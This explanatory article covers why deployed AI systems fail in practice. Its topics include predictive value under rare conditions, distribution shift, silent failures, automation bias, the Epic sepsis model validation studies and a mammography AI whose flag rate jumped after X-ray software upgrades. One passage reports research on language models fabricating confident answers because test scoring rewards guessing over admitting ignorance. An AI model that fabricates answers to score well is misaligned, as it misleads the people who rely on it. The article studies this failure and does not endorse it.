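# What goes wrong when AI systems run at scale in medicine, content generation and public services

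## Why a system that passed its tests can fail in use

Hospitals use software to estimate which patients are about to get worse, technology companies use it to answer people's questions, and government offices use it to work out who owes them money or which benefit claims to check. Such software usually goes through testing before it is put into use. Even when the results are good, it can fail in daily work, sometimes for years before anyone notices.

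The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the real world. The report says this gap exists partly because people use these systems in so many ways that testers can't anticipate every failure. But some failures could have been predicted with simple arithmetic, and others begin only after testing, when the data change.

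### Rules, statistical models and generative models

People use the word "AI" for at least three different kinds of software, and they fail differently.

In a system of fixed rules, a person writes the rule and the computer applies it without learning anything from data. For example, a rule might flag any two benefit claims that share a bank account. It fails wherever the assumption behind it is false, so it would wrongly flag every married couple whose claims use a joint account. The automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan were mostly failures of this kind.

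Developers build a statistical model from past records with known answers. A procedure searches the records for patterns that connect each case's details to its answer, and the resulting model gives new cases a score or a probability. Sepsis alerts, software that reads screening images and the Dutch fraud scores work roughly like this.

Generative models produce new content, usually text. They are used to write medical notes, answer questions about news and health, and run government chatbots. GPT-4o is a generative model from OpenAI, which withdrew an update to it in April 2025. The output of generative models is harder to score because a single sentence can be wrong in an otherwise correct paragraph.

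### Measuring a system that raises flags

Suppose software screens people for an illness and flags those it rates as likely to have it. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill.

Sensitivity and specificity are easy to confuse with positive predictive value. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity take the true outcome as given, though nobody knows it at the moment of prediction. A doctor who sees an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

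Most statistical models give a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Van Calster and colleagues want doctors to choose the threshold by weighing missed illness against false alarms. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. When asked, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

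Researchers often want a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and they usually use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a model can have an excellent AUROC and useless probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for the operation she needed.

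The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the events happen. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to be ill. A model can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women whose data had not been used to build it, which is called external validation. The AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but there were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied.

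### What rarity does to a good test

If a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, it flags 900 of the 1,000 ill people and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 healthy people, which is 4,950. Of the 5,850 people flagged, 900 are ill, or about 15%.

Now let the illness be ten times rarer and change nothing else. Only 90 flags are right, and 4,995 are wrong. The general formula, with *p* for the share of people who are ill, is

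$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

| Share of people who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Test data can look like the top row. In the ADNEX study, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. A clinic that sees mostly harmless tumours would get a lower positive predictive value from the same model, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

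Accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, is even more misleading. In the 1% example, the system is right about 95% of the time. Software that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time but would find no illness.

A low positive predictive value can be acceptable, depending on what follows a flag. In the 1% example, a flag raises a person's chance of being ill from 1% to 15%, which may well justify a cheap blood test. But if each flag triggers a demand for repayment, the same value means that 85 of every 100 demands are wrong, which is harder to justify.

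### Three ways for the data to change

In use, a system often won't keep the sensitivity and specificity it had in testing. Distribution shift, a change between the data that developers built or tested the system on and the data it receives in use, can cause this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts such shifts into three kinds.

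In the first kind, called covariate shift, the inputs change. A hospital might build a model from the records of patients aged 20 to 60 and then open a ward for people over 80. The link between age, pulse, blood pressure and illness has not changed, but the model learned from no patients that old, so its scores for them are extrapolations. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons. A single cartoon among the photographs would be an out-of-distribution case, meaning one input unlike those the system learned from.

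The frequency of the outcome can also change (label shift). A model might be built in summer, when 2% of people who come to a clinic with a cough have flu. In January, 20% do. Flu looks the same in each patient who has it, but the model's probabilities are now much too low. Disease frequency can also vary drastically between hospitals, and this affects calibration most, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. Simple models are easy to correct if somebody knows the new frequency.

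Concept drift, the third kind, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose a model has learned that patients with a certain blood result usually return to hospital within a month, and the hospital then introduces a drug that prevents most of these returns. The patients and their blood results have not changed, but the model's prediction is now wrong. A model can cause this drift itself. If nurses give extra care to everyone it flags, and the care works, the records will show flagged patients doing well. If developers train the next version on those records, it may wrongly rate such patients as low-risk.

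Real shifts are seldom so clean, and the trigger may be as ordinary as a laboratory result that now arrives an hour later. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months while the models stayed the same. Worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patient population. In one system, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, but the predicted risks had already drifted away from the observed rates. This single-author study covered one healthcare organisation and found associations, so it can't establish causation. It does give operators a reason to monitor calibration as well as the AUROC.

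### Failures without an alarm

A silent failure is wrong output that raises no alarm because the system keeps running normally, whereas users notice a crash at once. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for clinical systems that keep producing predictions, with no warning, after the data have changed. The predictions appear on the screen as usual and don't look odd.

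To find such a failure, someone has to compare the system's predictions with outcome labels, which record who was actually ill or committed fraud. These labels come late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the shortest wait was one to three days, for a transfer to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for a confirmed diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues add that labels may be expensive or may never arrive.

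Labels can also be wrong, or missing more often for some kinds of cases than for others. An office that investigates only the people its system flagged can count the false flags, but it learns nothing about the fraud the system missed, so it can't calculate sensitivity.

Averages also hide failures that affect a small group. Suppose a system is right for 95% of people, and its accuracy then falls to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of the population. Its overall accuracy is still almost 93%, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for noise.

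The people who work most closely with a system cannot be expected to notice that it is failing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge calibration across a population. For example, a nurse who sees three strange scores in a week cannot tell whether they occurred by chance or because the model is faulty.

### The person who checks

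Having a person review each output before acting on it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

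Sánchez reviews two experiments on how AI errors affect people who read medical images. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The second experiment tested ten British screening readers on cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

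These numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic. The first experiment used a sham product that made far more errors than a real one would, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The second was small and used an unusually difficult set of images. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, doctors did about as badly when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert, so the weakness may lie in how people take advice when they are unsure. Still, the direction of the effect is clear enough that an operator needs more than the presence of a human in the loop to show that errors are caught.

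### Fabrication in generated text

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a failure specific to generative models, in which they produce fluent content with no basis in the source or in fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to give the date only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

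Kalai and colleagues explain in two stages why language models produce false statements. Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text: it makes some strings of words likelier than others. In the first stage of training, developers fit this distribution to an enormous body of writing. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little to go on except that some date belongs in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when it is used to judge whether statements are valid. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

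Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who tune a model for high scores end up with one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored. Their proof doesn't predict how often any finished product fabricates answers, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would never fabricate.

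Some fabrications contradict material the model was given, such as a document it was asked to summarise, and a reader can find these by checking that material. Others contradict only facts about the outside world, and spotting them takes knowledge the reader may have been using the system to get. Sánchez suspects that confident, fluent prose also strengthens automation bias, though the studies in that review didn't test this directly.

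### One per cent of a large number

A system that produces ten million outputs a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100,000 errors a day. A clerk with the same error rate who handles 50 files a day makes one mistake every two days.

Rarer faults are in some ways more troublesome because they are harder to find in testing. If a system produces 10 million outputs a day, a fault that affects one output in 100,000 will occur about 100 times a day, but a tester who examines 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

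Errors in software often share a cause, so they can fall repeatedly on the same people. If a system makes 100,000 errors a day because it mishandles people with two surnames, they all fall on that group. Independent errors would be scattered across the whole population, and few people would suffer more than one.

Institutions that share a system can all wrongly refuse the same person. If three offices each wrongly refuse 1% of eligible applicants and their errors are independent, an eligible person who applies to all three has a one in a million chance of being refused by all of them. If the offices use the same software on the same data, the chance is one in a hundred. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested a version of this on standard fairness datasets and found that shared training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals, while the results for shared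 models were mixed.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a single algorithm raises the risk that some people will be excluded everywhere. They also argue that a system that combines many different algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, and often better. This is a fair reply to the claim that variety is always safer, but the applicant with two surnames still needs someone to find the fault in whichever system the offices have chosen.

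## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. Doctors try to start treatment early, using antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

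The early signs of sepsis are vague. Doctors can find it hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, sells the medical record software that serves 54% of American patients, according to its chief executive. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the first version takes data such as age, laboratory results and medication from the patient's record, multiplies each item by a fixed weight and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted this version.

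### The Michigan study of version 1

Three years after the release, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

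The model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of its flags were correct. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83.

The count of 843 correct flags overstates the benefit, because doctors had already given most of these patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them in time, so there were 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

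Wrong alerts take up staff time, and they also cause alert fatigue, in which people who see many wrong alerts start to dismiss all alerts without reading them, including the correct ones. The Michigan study didn't measure alert fatigue directly, but a system that flags 18% of all hospital stays, and is wrong about seven in eight of those, gives staff good reason to stop paying attention.

### Would tuning have helped?

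Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before launch. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a more specific complaint, that Michigan had set a low threshold.

A hospital committee at Michigan chose a threshold of 6 for real use, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have missed more than the 1,709 cases missed at 6, and a lower one would have flagged more than 18% of stays. The AUROC of 0.63 covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it.

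A later study, reported by TechTarget, found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed the alerts. When another report found the alerts slow, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did. Epic had made the opposite complaint in 2021. Both complaints may be fair, since every threshold has drawbacks, but together they suggest that version 1 had no good setting.

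Besides setting the threshold, a hospital can tune the system by deciding who sees an alert and what they do about it, which the Michigan study didn't test. But hospitals could not refit version 1 of the model to their own patients, because its weights were fixed.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model was already in use there, and doctors and nurses saw its alerts, with the threshold set at 6, as Epic recommended. Staff got alerts in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, or 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis at some point, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Alerts appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, which may explain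 some of the delay.

### A model that learned from doctors' actions

Late alerts are to be expected from the way Epic built version 1. The company built it from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its start from when clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would act, which isn't quite the same as when patients become ill. It also used antibiotics as an input.

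Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics ten minutes later. The order enters the patient's record, the score rises at the next update, and at 2:15 an alert appears for a patient the doctor is already treating. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares scores with outcomes will count the alert as correct and 45 minutes early, although it gave the doctor no new information. Statisticians call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it.

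*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such cases. The researchers took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and found when staff first showed signs of suspecting it by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered one of these before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

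| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so when a warning would have been most useful, version 1 could not tell patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't.

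Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 arises because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of version 1's drop could therefore reflect thin early data, and the rest is consistent with leakage. The study used a single medical centre, and an order for a lactate test is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking. Still, the study explains how the same model could look good in one evaluation and useless in another.

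### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A hospital can retrain this version on its own past patients. Epic also changed the outcome label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

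*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia (Emory) and Ohio (MetroHealth). All four had retrained the model before using it. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found, for each site, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

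| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

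The researchers ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. It did worse than the newer version at every site and every threshold. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its flags were correct.

However, catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for hospitals evaluating version 2. At that setting, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would catch more than 60% but with more false alarms. Each hospital has to find its own threshold, which takes staff and data that smaller hospitals may not have.

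The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large referral hospitals. Many patients at these hospitals already have abnormal blood pressure or failing organs for other reasons, so sepsis stands out less. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for version 1 at nine hospitals, where the model ranked patients less reliably if sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

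The last row of the table needs explanation. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore discarded first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, which also excluded any of these patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. For Emory the same calculation gives 54%. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" might reasonably assume the figure includes them.

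Despite the better results, many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Good ranking, many false alarms

Four in five flags at MetroHealth were wrong, despite a high AUROC of 0.92. Oregon's AUROC was lower, but a higher share of its flags were correct, largely because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

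The rarity of sepsis matters even more when each score counts as a separate prediction. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, say in the next four hours. For predictions of that kind, the AUROCs were still respectable, at 0.75 to 0.86, but only 2% to 4% of the alerts were correct.

The Michigan figures imply that sepsis followed within four hours for only about 240 of every 100,000 scores. Sensitivity was 25%, so the model flagged 60 of those 240. Specificity was 96%, so it also flagged 4% of the other 99,760 scores, producing about 3,990 false alarms. That is roughly 68 alerts for each correct one, which matches the study's figure of 69 apart from rounding.

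Staff wouldn't see all of these alerts. A patient whose score stays high for two hours produces eight, and hospitals usually silence the repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeats for eight hours after the first alert. This substantially reduced the total, but the share that were correct remained low. Over a whole hospital stay, the number of alerts per true case fell to between 4 and 8, which might suit a hospital that only wants to put patients on a watch list.

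*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of counting on the same patients. The preprint covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 scored patients in real time but staff didn't see the scores. Counting by prediction instead of by patient lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for each true one from 6 to 24.

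Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, their version of the method used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were mostly short, with a median of under five hours compared with almost a week for patients with sepsis, so there was less time for a false alarm.

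In this study, silencing also lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. This is probably because an early false alarm can block a later, useful one. If a nurse dismisses an alert at 9 a.m. and the system stays quiet until 5 p.m., staff get no warning if the patient develops sepsis at 3 p.m.

These results are worse for the model than those of Wong and colleagues, but the two studies aren't fully comparable. The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, without local retraining. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began soon after arrival, when scores were generally high, and an hour-by-hour comparison doesn't count that pattern in the model's favor.

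Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alerts should be correct for a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. Version 2 is far below this. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the share never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. But hospitals without the model often use simpler warning scores, which also produce false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says that UCHealth in Colorado had 19% fewer alerts with Epic's model than with one such score. That is the vendor's account, and fewer alerts are better only if they catch as many cases.

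### What counts as sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis. Researchers have to define it from what hospitals record, and the definition they choose changes a model's results. After the 2021 study, a Michigan researcher said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and Michigan had defined sepsis and its timing differently. He considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically useful.

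Dutta and colleagues tested how much this matters for version 2. They ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and the training of version 2 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
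| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

For the same patients and scores, one definition of sepsis counted more than twice as many cases as another. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC, but a smaller share of flags were correct than under Sepsis-3, partly because SEP-1 counted fewer than half as many cases. A vendor or critic could choose the definition that suits their argument, so comparing AUROCs from different studies is of little use unless the studies define sepsis the same way.

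Studies that use Sepsis-3 to test warning systems also miss some cases, because researchers identify suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, the study counts the patient as not having it. Such a patient would benefit most from an alert, but the study would record it as a false alarm.

Alerts can also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics that she would otherwise have ordered later or not at all. Those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct partly because it appeared. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since all four sites were using the model in patient care. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is some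 reassurance. But staff at those sites had already been getting alerts from version 1, so the earlier rate was also subject to this effect.

Version 2's scores might still follow doctors' actions, as the old model's did, because those actions still shape the label. The evidence is fairly encouraging. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, and the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly, which seems too generous given that last figure, though 0.75 is still much better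 than version 1's 0.47.

### Do the alerts help patients?

A model can rank patients well without improving their care. Neither of the large 2026 studies measured whether version 2 prevents deaths. In the Mass General Brigham study, staff never saw the scores, and Wong and colleagues designed their study to measure accuracy.

In response to Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other research had found the same model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

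The 44% comes from a study by Cull and colleagues, who compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues think the study has a high potential for bias, because it used billing codes to identify sepsis during a period when staff were paying more attention to the illness. Suppose a hospital records 100 serious cases one year and 20 of those patients die. The next year, staff who are watching more closely for sepsis also record 50 mild cases that they would once have coded as ordinary infections, and one of these patients dies. There are now 21 deaths among 150 patients, so the odds of death have fallen by about a third, although the hospital has saved nobody. There is no evidence that this effect explains the whole 44%, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule it out.

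A randomised trial avoids the problem, because both groups are treated in the same period under the same coding habits. MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department with version 1, and sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose care teams received alerts got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere, by Burgin and colleagues, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

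Version 1 could have helped even if it mostly flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, because a patient may then wait an hour for someone to prepare and deliver the drug. An alert to a pharmacist could shorten that wait even if it told the doctor nothing new. Tarabichi, who helped to run the MetroHealth project, gives a similar account of it in *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*. He describes the model as merely the tool that brought the team together in time, and gives more importance to how the staff organised their response. If he is right, a hospital that installs the same software without the pharmacists shouldn't expect the same result.

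## Screening images: breast X-rays in Europe and eye photographs in Asia

Screening software reads images rather than the patient records that sepsis models use, so its output depends on the machine that made the image as well as on the patient. A new X-ray machine, a software upgrade or a badly lit room can produce images unlike those the screening software was trained on. The software can score such an image like any other, or reject it and leave the decision to a person. The breast screening systems that researchers tested in Britain and Switzerland mostly scored these images. Google's system for eye photographs, which clinics in Thailand and India have used, rejects any image it rates as too poor in quality.

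### How breast screening works

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms, usually aged 50 to about 70, to have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every two or three years. About six to eight in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer.

In most European programmes, two specialists examine each woman's images, which is called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. If the images still look suspicious, the service calls the woman back for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Most women who are called back don't have cancer.

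Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, often because the woman notices a lump. Readers can see some of them when they look again at the earlier images, but others were invisible or had not yet begun to grow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures in which screening found only about 70% of cancers, despite double reading. Interval cancers are the best evidence of what a screening service misses, but counting them takes two or three years.

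Double reading also takes a lot of specialists' time, and many programmes are short of radiologists. AI systems score each mammogram by how suspicious it looks. A programme can use the score to replace one of the two readers, to decide which images need a second reader, or to alert a reader who may have overlooked something.

### Half of all women flagged in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial system called Mia on mammograms the NHS took of 55,916 women between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold at about 0.11. The screening service used a newer model of X-ray machine than the one Kheiron had used to calibrate Mia, though both came from the same manufacturer.

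Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women very well. But at the maker's threshold it would have flagged 47.7% of them, while the screening service had called back 5.0%.

The researchers then gave the company part of the data to choose new thresholds, and tested these on the 45,444 screenings the company had not used.

| Reader | Cancers flagged, of the 303 found by screening | Women flagged | Share of flags that were right |
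|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold | 298 | 48.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, local thresholds | 277 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 261 | 5.4% | 10.7% |

With the maker's threshold, Mia detected 21 more cancers than with the local thresholds, but it also raised about 16,000 more flags. Even with the local thresholds, it flagged more than twice as many women as the first human reader did.

The study was retrospective, so nobody was called back because of Mia, and in practice a panel would have dismissed many of its flags. Some of the flags listed as wrong in the table may also have been right. With the local thresholds, Mia flagged 47 of the 138 women who later had an interval cancer, including all three whose tumour was clearly visible on the earlier images.

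### An upgrade on the X-ray machine

The company had first chosen a single local threshold for all five of the service's machines. When the researchers plotted Mia's flags month by month, they saw a sudden jump at four machines, each on a different date that matched an upgrade of that X-ray machine's own software. Mia had flagged between 8% and 13% of women a month before the upgrade, and flagged between 24% and 39% afterwards.

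Mia itself had not changed. A change in the women screened is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to happen at each machine on the day it was upgraded. The human readers called women back about as often as before.

An X-ray machine measures how much radiation passes through each point of the breast, and its software turns those measurements into a picture, adjusting qualities such as contrast and sharpness. A radiologist can read a slightly crisper picture just as well as the old one. An AI system calculates its score from pixel values, using weights that its developers fitted to earlier pictures, so small changes across millions of pixels can add up to a different score. The upgrade in Aberdeen included several changes that might have had this effect, and the researchers didn't establish which was responsible.

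Suppose 1,000 healthy women attend a clinic whose threshold is 0.30. Before an upgrade, 100 of them score above 0.30, another 200 score between 0.20 and 0.30, and the rest score lower, so the system flags 100. The upgrade sharpens the edges of normal tissue, and because the system has learned to associate sharp edges with tumours, every score rises by 0.10. The middle 200 women now cross the threshold and the system flags 300, although nobody's health has changed. The upgrade doesn't change the women's ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.40, the system flags the original 100 again.

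Moving the threshold fully fixes the problem only if all the scores shift by a similar amount. If the new processing raised only the scores of women with dense breast tissue, some healthy women would move above women with cancer in the ranking, and changing the threshold would not correct the ranking.

In Aberdeen, two thresholds, about 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for those from after it, steadied the rate. But the second threshold was hard to set because few women screened after the upgrade had cancer, so the researchers had to add 35 cancer cases. A clinic that has just upgraded its machines won't have such cases yet. The researchers expected many centres to lack either the data or the expertise to reset a threshold themselves, and suggested a national framework could do it for them.

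### Google's system in the NHS

The Aberdeen study used one company's software at one service. Researchers from Google and several NHS hospitals have since tested Google's system on a larger scale. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) began with past mammograms from 115,973 women at five services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016.

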